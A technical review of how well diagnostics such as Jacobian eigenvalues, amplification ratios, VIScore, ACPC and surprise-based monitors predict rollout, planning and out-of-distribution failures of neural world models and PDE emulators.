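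### Twenty-nine simulators of chaotic waves

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the spectral radius in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*. They trained 29 networks on 150,000 samples from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where each state was the wave's height at 1,024 points. They then computed each network's Jacobian once, at a starting state outside the training set, and ran rollouts covering up to 100,000 of the original solver's time steps.

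Two of the networks output the next state directly. The other 27 output a rate of change, and a numerical integrator H turns it into a step:

next state = current state + Δt · H[network output]

The Jacobian of such a model is the identity matrix plus Δt times another matrix. With Δt = 0.001, the Jacobian's eigenvalues stay near 1 unless the other matrix is very large. Errors then pass from step to step almost unchanged, so the total error after p steps should be about p times the first one-step error. Ainslie and colleagues found that this estimate held closely after 2 and 11 steps, held more loosely after 101, and failed after 1,001, roughly where their derivation stops applying.

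The table shows five of the networks. MLPs are fully connected networks, and the growth rate is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, divided by the time step.

| Network | Time step | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate per unit time | Error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MLP | 0.001 | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| Direct FNO | 0.001 | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
| MLP with Euler integrator | 0.001 | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
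| FNO with Euler integrator | 0.001 | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |
| FNO with implicit Euler integrator | 0.1 | 1.0189 | 0.19 | 0.038 |

The direct networks failed within tens to hundreds of steps. The implicit network remained stable even though its eigenvalue is well above 1, because each of its steps covers a hundred times as much time. Its growth rate per unit time is close to that of the wave equation itself, whose exponent is on the order of 0.1. The raw eigenvalue could therefore be misleading, but growth per unit time separates the two direct networks from the rest.

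The numbers published by Ainslie and colleagues don't support their further claim that the largest eigenvalue also ranks models within the integrator group. Across the 24 networks with explicit integrators, the rank correlation between the eigenvalue and the ten-step error is about −0.4, so networks with larger eigenvalues tended to have smaller errors. The direct MLP also has a smaller eigenvalue than the direct FNO, but its error is 17 times as large.

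The eigenvalue could hardly have ranked the 24 networks, because the largest eigenvalue among them, 1.00034, adds less than 0.2% to the error over ten steps. The direct MLP's error is more than 400 times that of the Euler MLP, but its eigenvalue would add only about 25% over ten steps. Most of the difference must come from larger one-step errors or from temporary growth that the eigenvalue does not measure.

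They also propose a formula that combines the two causes. It is the one-variable formula above, where *a* is the largest eigenvalue and *d* is the measured one-step error. Its predictions of the error after ten steps were close to the actual errors for all 24 networks. But as they acknowledge, the growth factor contributed almost nothing in this test. Multiplying the one-step error by ten would have worked about as well. Measuring *d* also requires the true next state, so under new conditions the formula would be a shift test.

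An eigenvalue near 1 also doesn't show that a network has learned the wave equation well. The real equation damps the finest ripples so strongly that applying an Euler step of the same size to the exact linearised equation would be highly unstable. The trained networks avoid this because their rates of change are too smooth at fine scales. Several of the MLPs with integrators still gradually became unstable during the longest rollouts, as their one-step errors accumulated.

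### Which errors are the model's fault?

In a chaotic system, some growth of errors is physical and no training can remove it. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, separate this growth from growth that the model adds. One of their simulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has a one-step error of only 0.4%, but within four steps its normalised error exceeds 0.5, the threshold for losing forecast skill. In the one-variable formula, errors would have to grow by a factor of about 4.6 per step for the simulator to fail that soon. The equation multiplies small errors by about 1.018 per step on average, and at that rate the same one-step error would take 67 steps to reach 0.5. This comparison is rough because real growth depends on the state and the direction of the error, but it suggests that the simulator causes most of the growth.

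To measure the model's share properly, Bangera and Gupta record its one-step errors along a true trajectory. They then calculate what the total error would have been if the true system had carried those errors forward:

e*(n+1) = J_true e*(n) + d(n)

The amplification ratio is the actual rollout error divided by this hypothetical one:

amplification ratio = ‖e(n)‖ / ‖e*(n)‖

They compare the actual error with the hypothetical error after one Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. This was 11 to 123 steps for their four equations. On one equation, a residual network had a ratio of actual to hypothetical error of 1.0, so it passed errors on much as the real system would. A plain convolutional network had an actual error of 0.84 and a hypothetical error of 0.13, a ratio of more than 6.

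The ratio predicted well whether further training would help. Bangera and Gupta fine-tuned 74 networks, in five architectures and two sizes, to bring their Jacobians closer to the true Jacobian along the direction of the rollout error. They counted an error reduction of more than 10% as an improvement.

| Amplification ratio before fine-tuning | Networks improved |
|---|---|
| At most 1.25 | 1 of 34 |
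| Between 1.25 and 4 | 15 of 20 |
| At least 4 | 20 of 20 |

Among networks with a ratio of at least 4, the error fell by an average factor of 8 for the small ones (8,000 to 10,000 parameters) and 55 for the larger ones (about 33,000). For small networks with a ratio of at most 1.25, the error rose by an average factor of 1.7, because they had no excess growth to remove and fine-tuning made their one-step predictions less accurate. Bangera and Gupta chose the thresholds after seeing the results, though nearby thresholds gave a similar separation. Adding noise to the inputs during training worked about as well as matching Jacobians on the small networks, so a high ratio doesn't imply that the remedy must involve the Jacobian explicitly.

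The amplification ratio can't be used to forecast when a rollout will diverge, because computing it requires the rollout's actual error. It also requires the true system's Jacobian, which is available only with a differentiable solver. The ratio is useful for explaining a failure and choosing a remedy. If it is near 1, the only way to improve the rollout is to make better one-step predictions.

### A contracting model whose errors grow

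*A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) compares five architectures with similar numbers of parameters. The MLP predicts the next state from the current and initial states. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory, and the TCN combines a series of past states. The Neural ODE and CoRD both learn a rate of change and integrate it. Biswas trained them on a double pendulum, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow (a two-dimensional turbulent flow). He measured Jacobians for the last two systems, where the networks worked on latent states from a separately trained autoencoder.

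| Network | Typical spectral radius on true trajectories | Mean squared rollout error, wave | Mean squared rollout error, fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Above 1 | 0.445 | 0.182 |
| LSTM | Below 1 | 0.552 | 0.323 |
| TCN | Close to 1 | 0.903 | 0.207 |
| Neural ODE | Around 1 | 0.231 | 0.136 |
| CoRD | Around 1 | 0.194 | 0.136 |

The LSTM was less accurate than the MLP on both systems, although its Jacobians shrink errors and the MLP's amplify them. On the wave, the TCN's error was about four times that of the two integrating networks, despite a similar spectral radius. Biswas concludes that the Jacobians do not fully explain rollout behaviour. The one-step errors explain part of the difference, since they were largest for the LSTM and TCN and smallest for the Neural ODE and CoRD.

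Biswas also measured growth over several steps by running each model twice, from a latent state and from a slightly altered copy. The score, a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, is

(1/K) log₁₀(distance after K steps / initial distance)

Measuring sensitivity by perturbing a rollout requires no true future states. Researchers have perturbed rollouts of JEPA models in a similar way to study planning. The LSTM had one of the highest sensitivity scores of the five models, even though its Jacobians had suggested that it would damp errors.

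Biswas attributes the contradiction to drift. The Jacobians came from states on true trajectories, but the LSTM's large one-step errors soon take its rollouts to other states, where it may amplify errors. Another possible explanation is that the Jacobians covered only the latest latent state and left out the LSTM's memory, which also carries errors forward. For example, suppose a model predicts 0.5 times the current value plus 0.8 times the previous one. Errors in its rollouts grow by about 18% per step because both values carry them forward. The derivative with respect to the current value alone is 0.5, which wrongly suggests that errors halve at every step. The same omission could affect the TCN.

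*Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) gives clearer evidence that it matters which states the derivatives are evaluated at. It estimates the 20 largest Lyapunov exponents for models of Lorenz 96, a simple chaotic system often used to imitate the atmosphere, by evaluating the same learned Jacobian function along the model's own rollout and along the true trajectory. Using the true trajectory reduced the squared error in the exponents by 88.6% to 99.7%, depending on the training method. The learned derivatives were therefore fairly accurate at the states the real system visits, and much of the error arose because the rollouts visited different states.

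### Rollouts that do not respond to friction

A Jacobian measures the response to a small change in the state. It doesn't cover a change in something outside the state, such as the friction of the ground. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested this kind of change with the imagined kinematic-consistency error, or iKCE. It measures how far each predicted state departs from a simple extrapolation of the one before:

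iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂(t+1) − kin(x̂(t))‖²

Here x̂ is the predicted state in a rollout of T steps and kin is the extrapolation. In the main experiment, x̂ contains the height and vertical velocity of a simulated two-legged walker, and kin assumes that the velocity stays constant. A simulator that only continued the current motion would score zero. Real physics scores above zero because forces change the velocity, so a low iKCE does not indicate accuracy. The relevant signal is a change in the score when the physical conditions change.

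For a pendulum, the score is roughly proportional to the square of the acceleration. Doubling the rod's length halves the acceleration at every angle, so the real pendulum's score falls to about a quarter over swings of the same width. A network that receives only angle and velocity makes the same predictions for both lengths, so its score doesn't change.

Schäfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in DreamerV3, a recurrent world model whose policy learns from the model's own rollouts. They varied friction over 13 values from 0.1 to 1.7 times normal, gave the model five observations at each value, and let it continue the motion. As friction fell, the policy's average reward in the physics engine dropped from about 650 to 200. The model's iKCE over 64 steps hardly changed; its highest value was 1.32 times its lowest.

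On logarithmic scales, the slope of the model's iKCE against friction was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.096 to 0.082. Two more training seeds also gave slopes indistinguishable from zero. In the physics engine the slope was −0.220, so a tenfold reduction in friction raises iKCE by about 66%. (The paper's figure of about 25% is for a reduction by a factor of 2.7.) The model's iKCE did respond to noise added to the observed joint angles.

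The first model was trained only at normal friction, so it could not learn what friction does. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another on the full range of friction. Its slope was −0.026, again close to zero, while the slope in the physics engine with its policy was −0.114. The difference was not statistically significant. Five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one cycle of the walk, which may be too little for any model to infer the friction.

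iKCE requires observations from the new conditions, so it is a shift test. But a flat score can't be used to predict at which friction the policy will fail, because it is the same whether the reward is 650 or 200. At best, it is a sign that the rollouts don't respond to friction and will be wrong wherever friction matters. Schäfer and colleagues call the measure "structural, not predictive". They did not compare it with the rollouts' distance from the true motion, and the falling reward measures the policy's performance rather than the simulator's accuracy.

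### Sensitivity under new conditions

A Jacobian measured on training trajectories describes the network only near those trajectories, which limits its use for predicting OOD failure. A pendulum network that has learned the linear rule has the same Jacobian at every angle, with a spectral radius of 1, so even computing it at 90 degrees would not reveal the failure there. The rollout fails because of the one-step error, which depends on the true rule and which the Jacobian does not measure.

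Jacobians on familiar data can still show differences that are harder to detect in predictions. Among the networks with acceleration −(g/L)(θ − cθ³), changing c from 0 to 1/6 alters the acceleration at 10 degrees by only 0.5% but its slope by 1.5%, so the nonlinear term has three times the relative effect on the slope. Using the slope to forecast behaviour at 90 degrees would still require assuming that the cubic formula holds that far out, which data from small swings cannot confirm.

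None of the three main Jacobian studies tested such a forecast. Ainslie and colleagues started from a new state but kept the same equation, and Bangera and Gupta generated their training and test trajectories by the same recipe. Biswas grouped the test trajectories by energy or a similar quantity but drew them from the same range as the training data. The models' own errors caused the only shift in these rollouts, and even then the spectral radius did not reliably predict which model would do best.

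In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026), an added loss that encourages consistent predictions over different horizons reduced the average spectral radius of the Jacobians from 1.285 to 1.018 in short training runs on videos of moving digits. In a separate set of tasks, scored from 0 to 5, the loss raised the average score by 0.64 under familiar conditions and lowered it by 0.70 under new ones. Lower sensitivity may have reduced OOD accuracy, but these results can't establish that because the paper doesn't report Jacobians and OOD scores for the same models.

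Bangera and Gupta point to a similar drawback in an earlier study by Nie and Suzuki, who penalised large Jacobians during training. Rollouts improved, but the one-step error on an OOD test rose from 0.009 to 0.036. If errors add up without being amplified or damped, a model with four times the one-step error reaches the failure level in a quarter of the steps. The penalty can make up for this only if the original model strongly amplified its errors, and Nie and Suzuki did not report how much it amplified them.

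## Which measurements predict that planning with the model will fail?

A planner can take a model outside its training data, even if the model's errors hardly grow, by choosing actions that no recording contains. It also favours action sequences whose results the model overestimates. For example, LeWorldModel's planner compares hundreds of sequences and is likely to select one for which the model wrongly predicts a good result.

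Suppose a planner compares 300 plans. The model predicts 299 of them exactly, and the best of these ends 2 cm from the goal. It predicts that the remaining plan will end 1 cm from the goal, but that plan actually ends 30 cm away. The average error is only about 0.1 cm, yet the planner picks the plan that ends 30 cm away.

### A bound on the planner's loss

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much such mistakes can cost. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the distance that the model predicts. The planner chooses the plan û with the lowest predicted distance, while u* is the candidate that would really end closest. If g is the largest difference between D̂ and D for any candidate, then

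D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2g

The bound follows from three inequalities. The true cost of the chosen plan is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is at most that of u*, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The predicted cost of u* is at most its true cost plus g. Together, these show that the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of u* by at most 2g. Two plans are enough to reach this bound. If their true costs are 2 and 4, and the model predicts just over 3 for the better one and just under 3 for the worse, then g is about 1 and the planner picks the worse plan, whose true cost is 2 higher.

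Unlike the bound by Cui and colleagues, this one holds even if planning visits different states from training. It assumes that the planner finds the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and carries it out in full, and it compares that plan only with the other candidates. The predicted and true costs are both distances in latent space, so a plan with a low true cost can still leave the real block far from its target.

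A small g is enough for good planning but isn't necessary. If a model makes every plan look 10 units worse than it is, g is 10 but the planner still picks the best plan. You et al. therefore go too far in calling agreement between predicted and true costs the "sole objective for control". Computing g also requires the true result of every candidate plan, so it can't be used to forecast failure.

They also argue that only underestimated costs do harm, and that a linear model can't have what they call a hole, a plan that looks best but is bad. The pendulum network is a counterexample to both claims. Suppose a motor has to hold the pendulum still at 60 degrees, and the network has learned the motor's effect correctly but uses −(g/L)θ for gravity. It overestimates gravity's pull at 60 degrees by 21%, so the planner chooses a torque that is 21% too large. Gravity can't balance that torque at any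 angle, and the real pendulum goes over the top. The network is linear and its predicted cost has a single minimum, but that minimum is at the wrong torque. The network also predicts that the correct torque would let the pendulum swing back to 39 degrees, so it overestimates that torque's cost, which keeps the planner from choosing it.

Average error on familiar data does not bound g, because a model can be exact on every training state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. You et al. infer that the correlation between this error and planning success must tend to zero, but that doesn't follow. The two could still be closely related in practice, and only experiments can show whether they are.

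### One-step error

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained the released LeWorldModel for Push-T for five more epochs (passes through the data) with three random seeds, saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch. To measure errors in physical units, they fitted a decoder that turns the latent states of real images into positions and angles, froze it, and applied it to the predicted latent states. The last column of the table covers test episodes in which the block starts in a part of the workspace that the training data rarely cover.

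| Extra epochs | One-step error, relative to the start | Planning success | Success from rarely covered positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 68% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 62% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 61% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

One-step error had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.010) over the fifteen checkpoints from the first extra epoch onwards, whereas a good predictor's correlation would be close to −1. Including the original model changes the correlation to −0.88, but that figure depends almost entirely on the difference between the original model and the rest.

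Success from rarely covered positions stayed below 90%, so the task still left room for improvement. But the evidence for a correlation of zero is weak. Even if the fifteen checkpoints were independent, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and they come from only three training runs. Their errors also span just 15%, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation of 50 episodes can't resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 points. Small differences in one-step error are therefore a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, but this experiment doesn't show whether large ones matter.

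On other tasks, even large reductions in prediction error improved planning little or not at all. Further training in Two-Room reduced one-step error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to 3.1). *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Removing LeWorldModel's SIGReg term reduced its five-step latent error by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task. The latent space had collapsed, which SIGReg normally prevents. Using a decoder to measure errors in physical units would help expose such a collapse.

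The amount of training data near the block's starting position, which can be measured without the model, was more informative in Push-T. In an evaluation of the original model with ten planning seeds, success was 18.3 points higher from the most densely covered positions than from the sparsest, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 39.4. But the sparse positions lie near the edges of the workspace, where pushing the block may be harder for other reasons. When Cheung and He raised the sparse regions' share of training samples from 27% to 44%, success there rose by only 1.2 points, which noise in their evaluation could easily explain.

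### Errors over a planned trajectory

One improvement is to measure errors over whole rollouts, on the states that the planner's candidates reach. You et al. did this for models like LeWorldModel on Push-T and Two-Room, with two training objectives and three seeds for each task. Across these runs, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with ordinary prediction loss and 0.62 with rollout accuracy on planner-reachable states.

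With twelve runs, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. You et al. also report that selecting models by rollout accuracy worked no better than selecting them by success. The measurement is a shift test because it requires carrying out the planner's candidate actions in the environment and recording what happens.

The researchers also tried a measure that needs only the frozen model and familiar data. It uses the Jacobian to estimate how much the predictor's output changes when its input moves away from the training data. This sensitivity rose to about 10 or 11 during training, while the one-step error fell to about 0.01. But they describe the measure as a way to understand the mechanism, not to predict which training run will plan well.

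### Readable positions and bad plans

A linear probe doesn't need the planner's states either, but it tests only the encoder. In Two-Room, probes recover the agent's position from LeWorldModel at least as well as from PLDM, yet LeWorldModel's planning success is 87% and PLDM's is 97% in the results quoted by Wu and colleagues. The gap is unlikely to be due to bad luck in LeWorldModel's evaluation, because Cheung and He measured between 82% and 88% for the released model across planning seeds. A readable position helps little if the planner's cost function doesn't reflect it, and Kang, Oh and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's cost ranked action sequences on this task only a little better than chance.

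Probe scores are more useful for comparing similar models. Among checkpoints of LeWorldModel and its VISReg variant, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation between probe R² and planning success of 0.71 on Two-Room but only 0.38 on Push-T.

### VIScore

Wu and colleagues designed VIScore to cover the predictor and the planner as well as the encoder. It multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1:

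VIScore = erf(d / (2√2 σ)) × min(m / 82, 1) × (1 − p)

The first factor, veracity, compares the model's rollout error with the precision the task requires. The latent distance d corresponds to the task's tolerance, which in Push-T is 20 pixels and 20 degrees. The typical latent error at the end of a rollout of recorded actions is σ. Erf turns their ratio into a number below 1. If the errors were one-dimensional and normally distributed, veracity would be the probability of staying within half the tolerance. Rescaling the latent space multiplies d and σ by the same factor, so veracity can be compared between models, unlike raw latent errors.

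Influence measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable futures. It depends on

m = ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ)

where λᵢ is, for each of a set of latent directions, the variance that changes of action produce divided by the variance of the prediction error. A direction in which actions move the final state three times as far as a typical error has λ = 9 and adds 1.15 to m. Other researchers use m on its own under the name empowerment. Wu and colleagues found that planning success stopped rising much with m beyond a certain level, so they capped it at 82, a value they chose on a development set.

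The third factor, sobriety, tests for errors that a planner would exploit. Wu's team took 64 moments from expert recordings, set the goal to the state the expert actually reached, and ran a small search inside the model for an action sequence with a lower predicted cost than the expert's. The fraction of cases in which the search succeeds is p. Because the expert's actions reach the goal exactly, a lower predicted cost for other actions reveals an error in the model. The test ignores the size of the improvement, so a very accurate model can score badly if the search finds many trivial improvements.

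For example, take a model with a tolerance d of 2, a rollout error σ of 1 and an m of 60, for which the search beats the expert in 16 of the 64 cases. Its veracity is 0.68, its influence 0.73 and its sobriety 0.75, which gives a VIScore of 0.37.

The table shows rank correlations with planning success when checkpoints from several tasks are ranked together. Straightness measures how closely the latent states along a recorded trajectory follow a straight line.

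| Test set | Checkpoints | VIScore | Probe R² | Straightness | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 137 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| New training runs | 103 | 0.91 | 0.61 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| Other kinds of model | 23 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| A new maze task | 20 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

VIScore's main advantage is in comparing models across tasks. Within a single task, empowerment does about as well. On the new training runs, empowerment's correlations were 0.73 for Push-T, 0.82 for the reaching task and 0.86 for Two-Room, while VIScore's were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.83. Someone choosing among checkpoints for one task would gain little from VIScore's other two factors. The maze results come from only two training runs.

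The combined rankings leave out the cube task, where VIScore's correlation on the development set was −0.29. Wu and colleagues explain that success rates on this task differed too little to rank reliably, and that success depends on whether the gripper closes on the block, which none of the three factors measures. The score's usefulness also depends on the planner. On a smaller set of 36 checkpoints, its combined correlation was 0.81 with the standard planner but 0.12 with one that improves a single plan step by step. That planner did much worse on some tasks than on others, which changed the success rates without a matching change in the scores.

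VIScore can be computed before any planning is run, because it needs only the frozen model and recordings like the model's training data. It takes about seven seconds per checkpoint, while an ordinary planning evaluation takes at least 20 times as long. But none of the test sets was out of distribution for the models. The new training runs and the other kinds of model were tested on familiar tasks, and the maze was new to the score but not to the models tested on it. The paper does not report VIScore for its one OOD planning test, which used six new block shapes, so it is unknown whether the score can predict OOD planning failure.

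### Comparing a clean view with a disturbed one

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, did test planning under a shift, in which the appearance of the scene changes. Adding visual noise to the camera images reduced LeWorldModel's planning success by 75 points on Push-T and by 22 to 41 points on three other tasks. Their measure, action-conditioned predictive consistency (ACPC), shows how far such a disturbance changes the model's predictions. They encode a clean series of images and a disturbed copy, roll both forward under the same actions, and compare the predicted latent states:

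ACPC = √( (1/H) Σ ‖clean prediction(k) − disturbed prediction(k)‖² ), for k = 1 to H

The standard rollout length H is eight steps. A low value means that the two rollouts stay close together.

ACPC limits how much the disturbance can change the prediction error. Let u be the clean rollout, v the disturbed one and y the true future, each written as one long vector with the same weights, so that ACPC is ‖v − u‖. The triangle inequality states that going from v to y directly is never longer than going through u:

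‖v − y‖ ≤ ‖v − u‖ + ‖u − y‖

The disturbed error can therefore exceed the clean error by at most ACPC. Exchanging u and v shows that the clean error can't exceed the disturbed one by more than that either, so

|disturbed error − clean error| ≤ ACPC

ACPC bounds how much a disturbance can change the prediction error. If the clean error is 3 and ACPC is 2, the disturbed error lies between 1 and 5. The proof uses the true future, but computing ACPC does not require it. Because the bound covers only the change in error, ACPC can be zero even when the predictions are wrong. For example, a pendulum network that gets the correct angle from both a red bob and a black one has zero ACPC for that color change. If it has learned the linear rule, its rollouts from 90 degrees are equally wrong for both colors.

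ACPC carried information that simpler measures did not. An and colleagues fitted regressions to predict how much the rollout error would change under noise. When a regression already used the noise strength, the distance between the encoded views and one-step ACPC, adding eight-step ACPC reduced its average prediction error by 56%. The resulting regression was also 51% more accurate than a version that used eight-step rollouts with the wrong actions.

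### Why a stable model also has to separate states

To judge a whole model, An and colleagues compute ACPC for 100 recorded histories and divide each value by the distance the latent state normally moves in one step. The invariance radius (IR) is the 90th percentile of the results. A low radius means disturbances have little effect even on the more sensitive histories.

A model that maps every image to the same latent state would have a radius of zero, so they add a second measure. For each history, they find a nearby one with a different state label, such as a block on the other side of the median position, and roll both forward under the same actions. The separation rate is

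SR = share of these pairs whose rollouts differ by more than IR + 0.10

with the differences scaled in the same way as the radius. Training LeWorldModel on Two-Room without SIGReg shows why this matters. The collapsed model had a radius of 0.048, lower than any of the healthy models, but its separation rate was 0.066 and it succeeded in only 33% of attempts. The healthy models had separation rates of at least 0.967 and success rates of at least 96%.

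A high separation rate isn't enough to predict successful planning either. One Push-T model trained with noisy images kept a rate of 0.939 on shrunken images, but its radius was 17% larger and its planning success almost 20 points lower than those of the model trained without noise.

An and colleagues tested the two measures as a screen on 108 versions of LeWorldModel, covering four tasks, nine levels of training noise and three seeds. A version succeeded if it regained at least 80% of the possible improvement on noisy images and lost no more than five points on clean ones. The screen usually accepted versions whose radius was at most 0.3 times that of the model trained without noise and whose separation rate was at least 0.95. When the researchers chose these thresholds on two or three tasks and applied them to the rest, the balanced accuracy (the average of the screen's accuracy on successful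 versions and on failed ones) was 0.90. When they chose the thresholds only on the reaching task, it was 0.72.

All 77 versions that passed the radius test also passed the separation test, so the separation rate never changed a decision in this experiment. A rule based only on training noise, which accepts every version trained with a noise level of at least 0.03, agrees with the overall result for 33 of the 36 combinations of task and noise level. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it shows that the result could mostly be predicted without looking inside the models. Training settings were also a strong rival predictor for the parentheses models of Li and colleagues.

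Blurred and shrunken images were a harder test because no model had trained on them. For each of 24 combinations of task, seed and disturbance, the researchers compared a model trained with strong noise to one trained without. The noise-trained model met their standard for improvement in 15 cases, so always predicting an improvement would have been right that often. In 22 cases, the change in a score that combines the two measures correctly indicated whether the model met the standard. The fixed thresholds did not transfer as well. They would have accepted the noise-trained model in only six cases, all on the reaching task.

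The screen tests for a particular shift, so an engineer has to know which disturbance to expect. An engineer who expects blur, for example, can create the test images by blurring familiar ones. The screen also requires state labels, recorded future frames, a reference model, and thresholds set using planning results under a shift. It can't detect a problem that leaves the starting images unchanged, such as a more slippery block.

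### Repairing part of the error

The study by Min and colleagues was designed to find which part of a model causes bad choices. From one simulator state, they ran 300 candidate plans both in the simulator and in the model. They then split the model's error into two parts. The centre error is the error in the average end state over all the plans, and the response error is the error in how each plan's end state differs from that average. The two parts add up exactly:

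mean squared error = centre error² + mean of response error²

Suppose the latent state is a single number and the goal is 0. Plan A actually ends at 1 and plan B at 2, but the model predicts 6 for A and 5 for B, so the planner wrongly chooses B. The squared centre error is 16 and the squared response error is 1. Correcting only the centre gives predictions of 2 and 1, so the planner still chooses B. Correcting only the responses gives 5 and 6, so the planner chooses A, even though nearly all of the error remains. The effect of a centre error depends on where the goal is, however. With a goal of 4, B is the better plan, but predictions of 5 and 6 would still lead the planner to choose A.

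Min and colleagues made such corrections for four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states for each task. The centre error was clearly the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of these, correcting only the responses gave a better ranking of plans and a better top 30 than correcting only the centre, even though it left more prediction error. Correcting only the centre had no clear advantage on either measure in any combination. But in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the centre worked better on Push-T and the reaching task, so neither correction is always better. The candidate plans for all the models came from LeWorldModel's planner, and the results might differ with plans from each model's own planner.

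They did not repair the representation or the planner in the same way, but they tested the representation by replacing each predicted end state with the encoded image of the plan's real outcome. For LeWorldModel on the reaching task, this raised the rank correlation between the latent cost and the physical error from 0.464 to 0.975, so nearly all of the lost correlation came from prediction. On Push-T, it rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so a substantial problem remains in the representation or in the use of latent distance as a cost. On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero for all five kinds of model tested, so better predictions alone would not have ranked these plans correctly. The bound by You and colleagues does not cover this case, because the planner could choose a bad plan even if the predicted latent costs were perfect. However, the ranking test is demanding because the candidates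 came from the last round of the planner's search, and LeWorldModel still succeeds in about three quarters of its attempts on the cube task.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the encoder. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) changed single actions in a simulation of soft objects. In 41.5% of cases, the objects moved differently but the next images were identical, so no model could have learned the difference from those images. Where the effect was clearly visible, the median squared change in the model's prediction was only 0.5% of the change in the encoded outcome for one training seed and 2.2% for another. Changing the latent state by a matching amount changed the predictions far more, so the predictor could respond to the latent state but made little use of the action. Subramanian did not test planning.

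These corrections require the true result of every candidate plan, so they can help explain a failure after the fact but can't predict it. Anyone who already has those results can just choose the best plan. Min and colleagues therefore tried to improve the responses through training, in 72 runs with six objectives. On the reaching task, one objective reduced the response error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training for the same number of updates, but planning success changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). None of the added objectives tested in full planning produced a clear gain.

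## Can latent states give warning while the model is running?

VIScore and ACPC score a whole model, but a runtime warning has to identify which of a model's predictions are bad. It can use observations from the new conditions as they arrive, but it must come before the failure to be useful.

### Scoring a warning

The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that do. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, and AUROC summarises the trade-off over all thresholds.

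If a monitor detects 88% of failed grasps and wrongly flags 8% of successful ones, the share of its alarms that are correct still depends on how often grasps fail.

| Failures per 1,000 grasps | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 440 | 40 | 92% |
| 100 | 88 | 72 | 55% |
| 20 | 18 | 78 | 18% |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 2% |

If half of the attempts in a test set fail, alarms will look far more trustworthy than they would be on a robot that rarely fails.

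Frequent scoring also produces more false alarms. If a monitor scores 30 frames a second and each frame independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of trouble-free 20-second runs will contain at least one.

A detector's lead time is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In a sorting task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), one of the seven detectors compared raised the earliest alarms and detected 93% of failures, but it also flagged 80% of successful runs.

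### Surprise

Surprise is the mismatch between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures it as a distance:

surprise(t) = ‖z(t) − ẑ(t)‖

In DreamerV3, the model predicts a probability distribution over latent states. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, therefore use the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the current observation:

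surprise(t) = KL[ q(z | history, observation) ‖ p(z | history) ]

For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are a distance d apart, this equals d²/(2σ²), a squared distance measured relative to the model's uncertainty.

High surprise can come from a wrong prediction or a wrong observation. *When World Models Lie* treats it as evidence against the prediction and makes the robot's safety filter more cautious, while Zollicoffer and colleagues treat it as a sign of faulty sensors. They trained agents with several sensors, hiding some at random, then corrupted sensors with noise, glare, jitter and other faults. At each step, the agent searched for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise. In a driving simulator, this kept rewards high as up to five sensors failed, although at least one sensor always stayed intact.

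An agent with a single sensor has no alternative input, so it rejects a bad observation and continues from its own prediction. In these experiments, it rejected an observation when the image reconstruction error was at least five standard deviations from its normal average. Zollicoffer and colleagues also adapted the method to Cosmos, a video generator, and tested it on corrupted input videos of a robot pouring. Rejecting or cleaning bad frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures the video's quality, consistency and smoothness, but not whether the predicted motion was correct.

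These tests corrupted the sensors but did not change the physics. If a road turned icy, the observations would be accurate, and an agent that rejected them as surprising would be left with wrong predictions.

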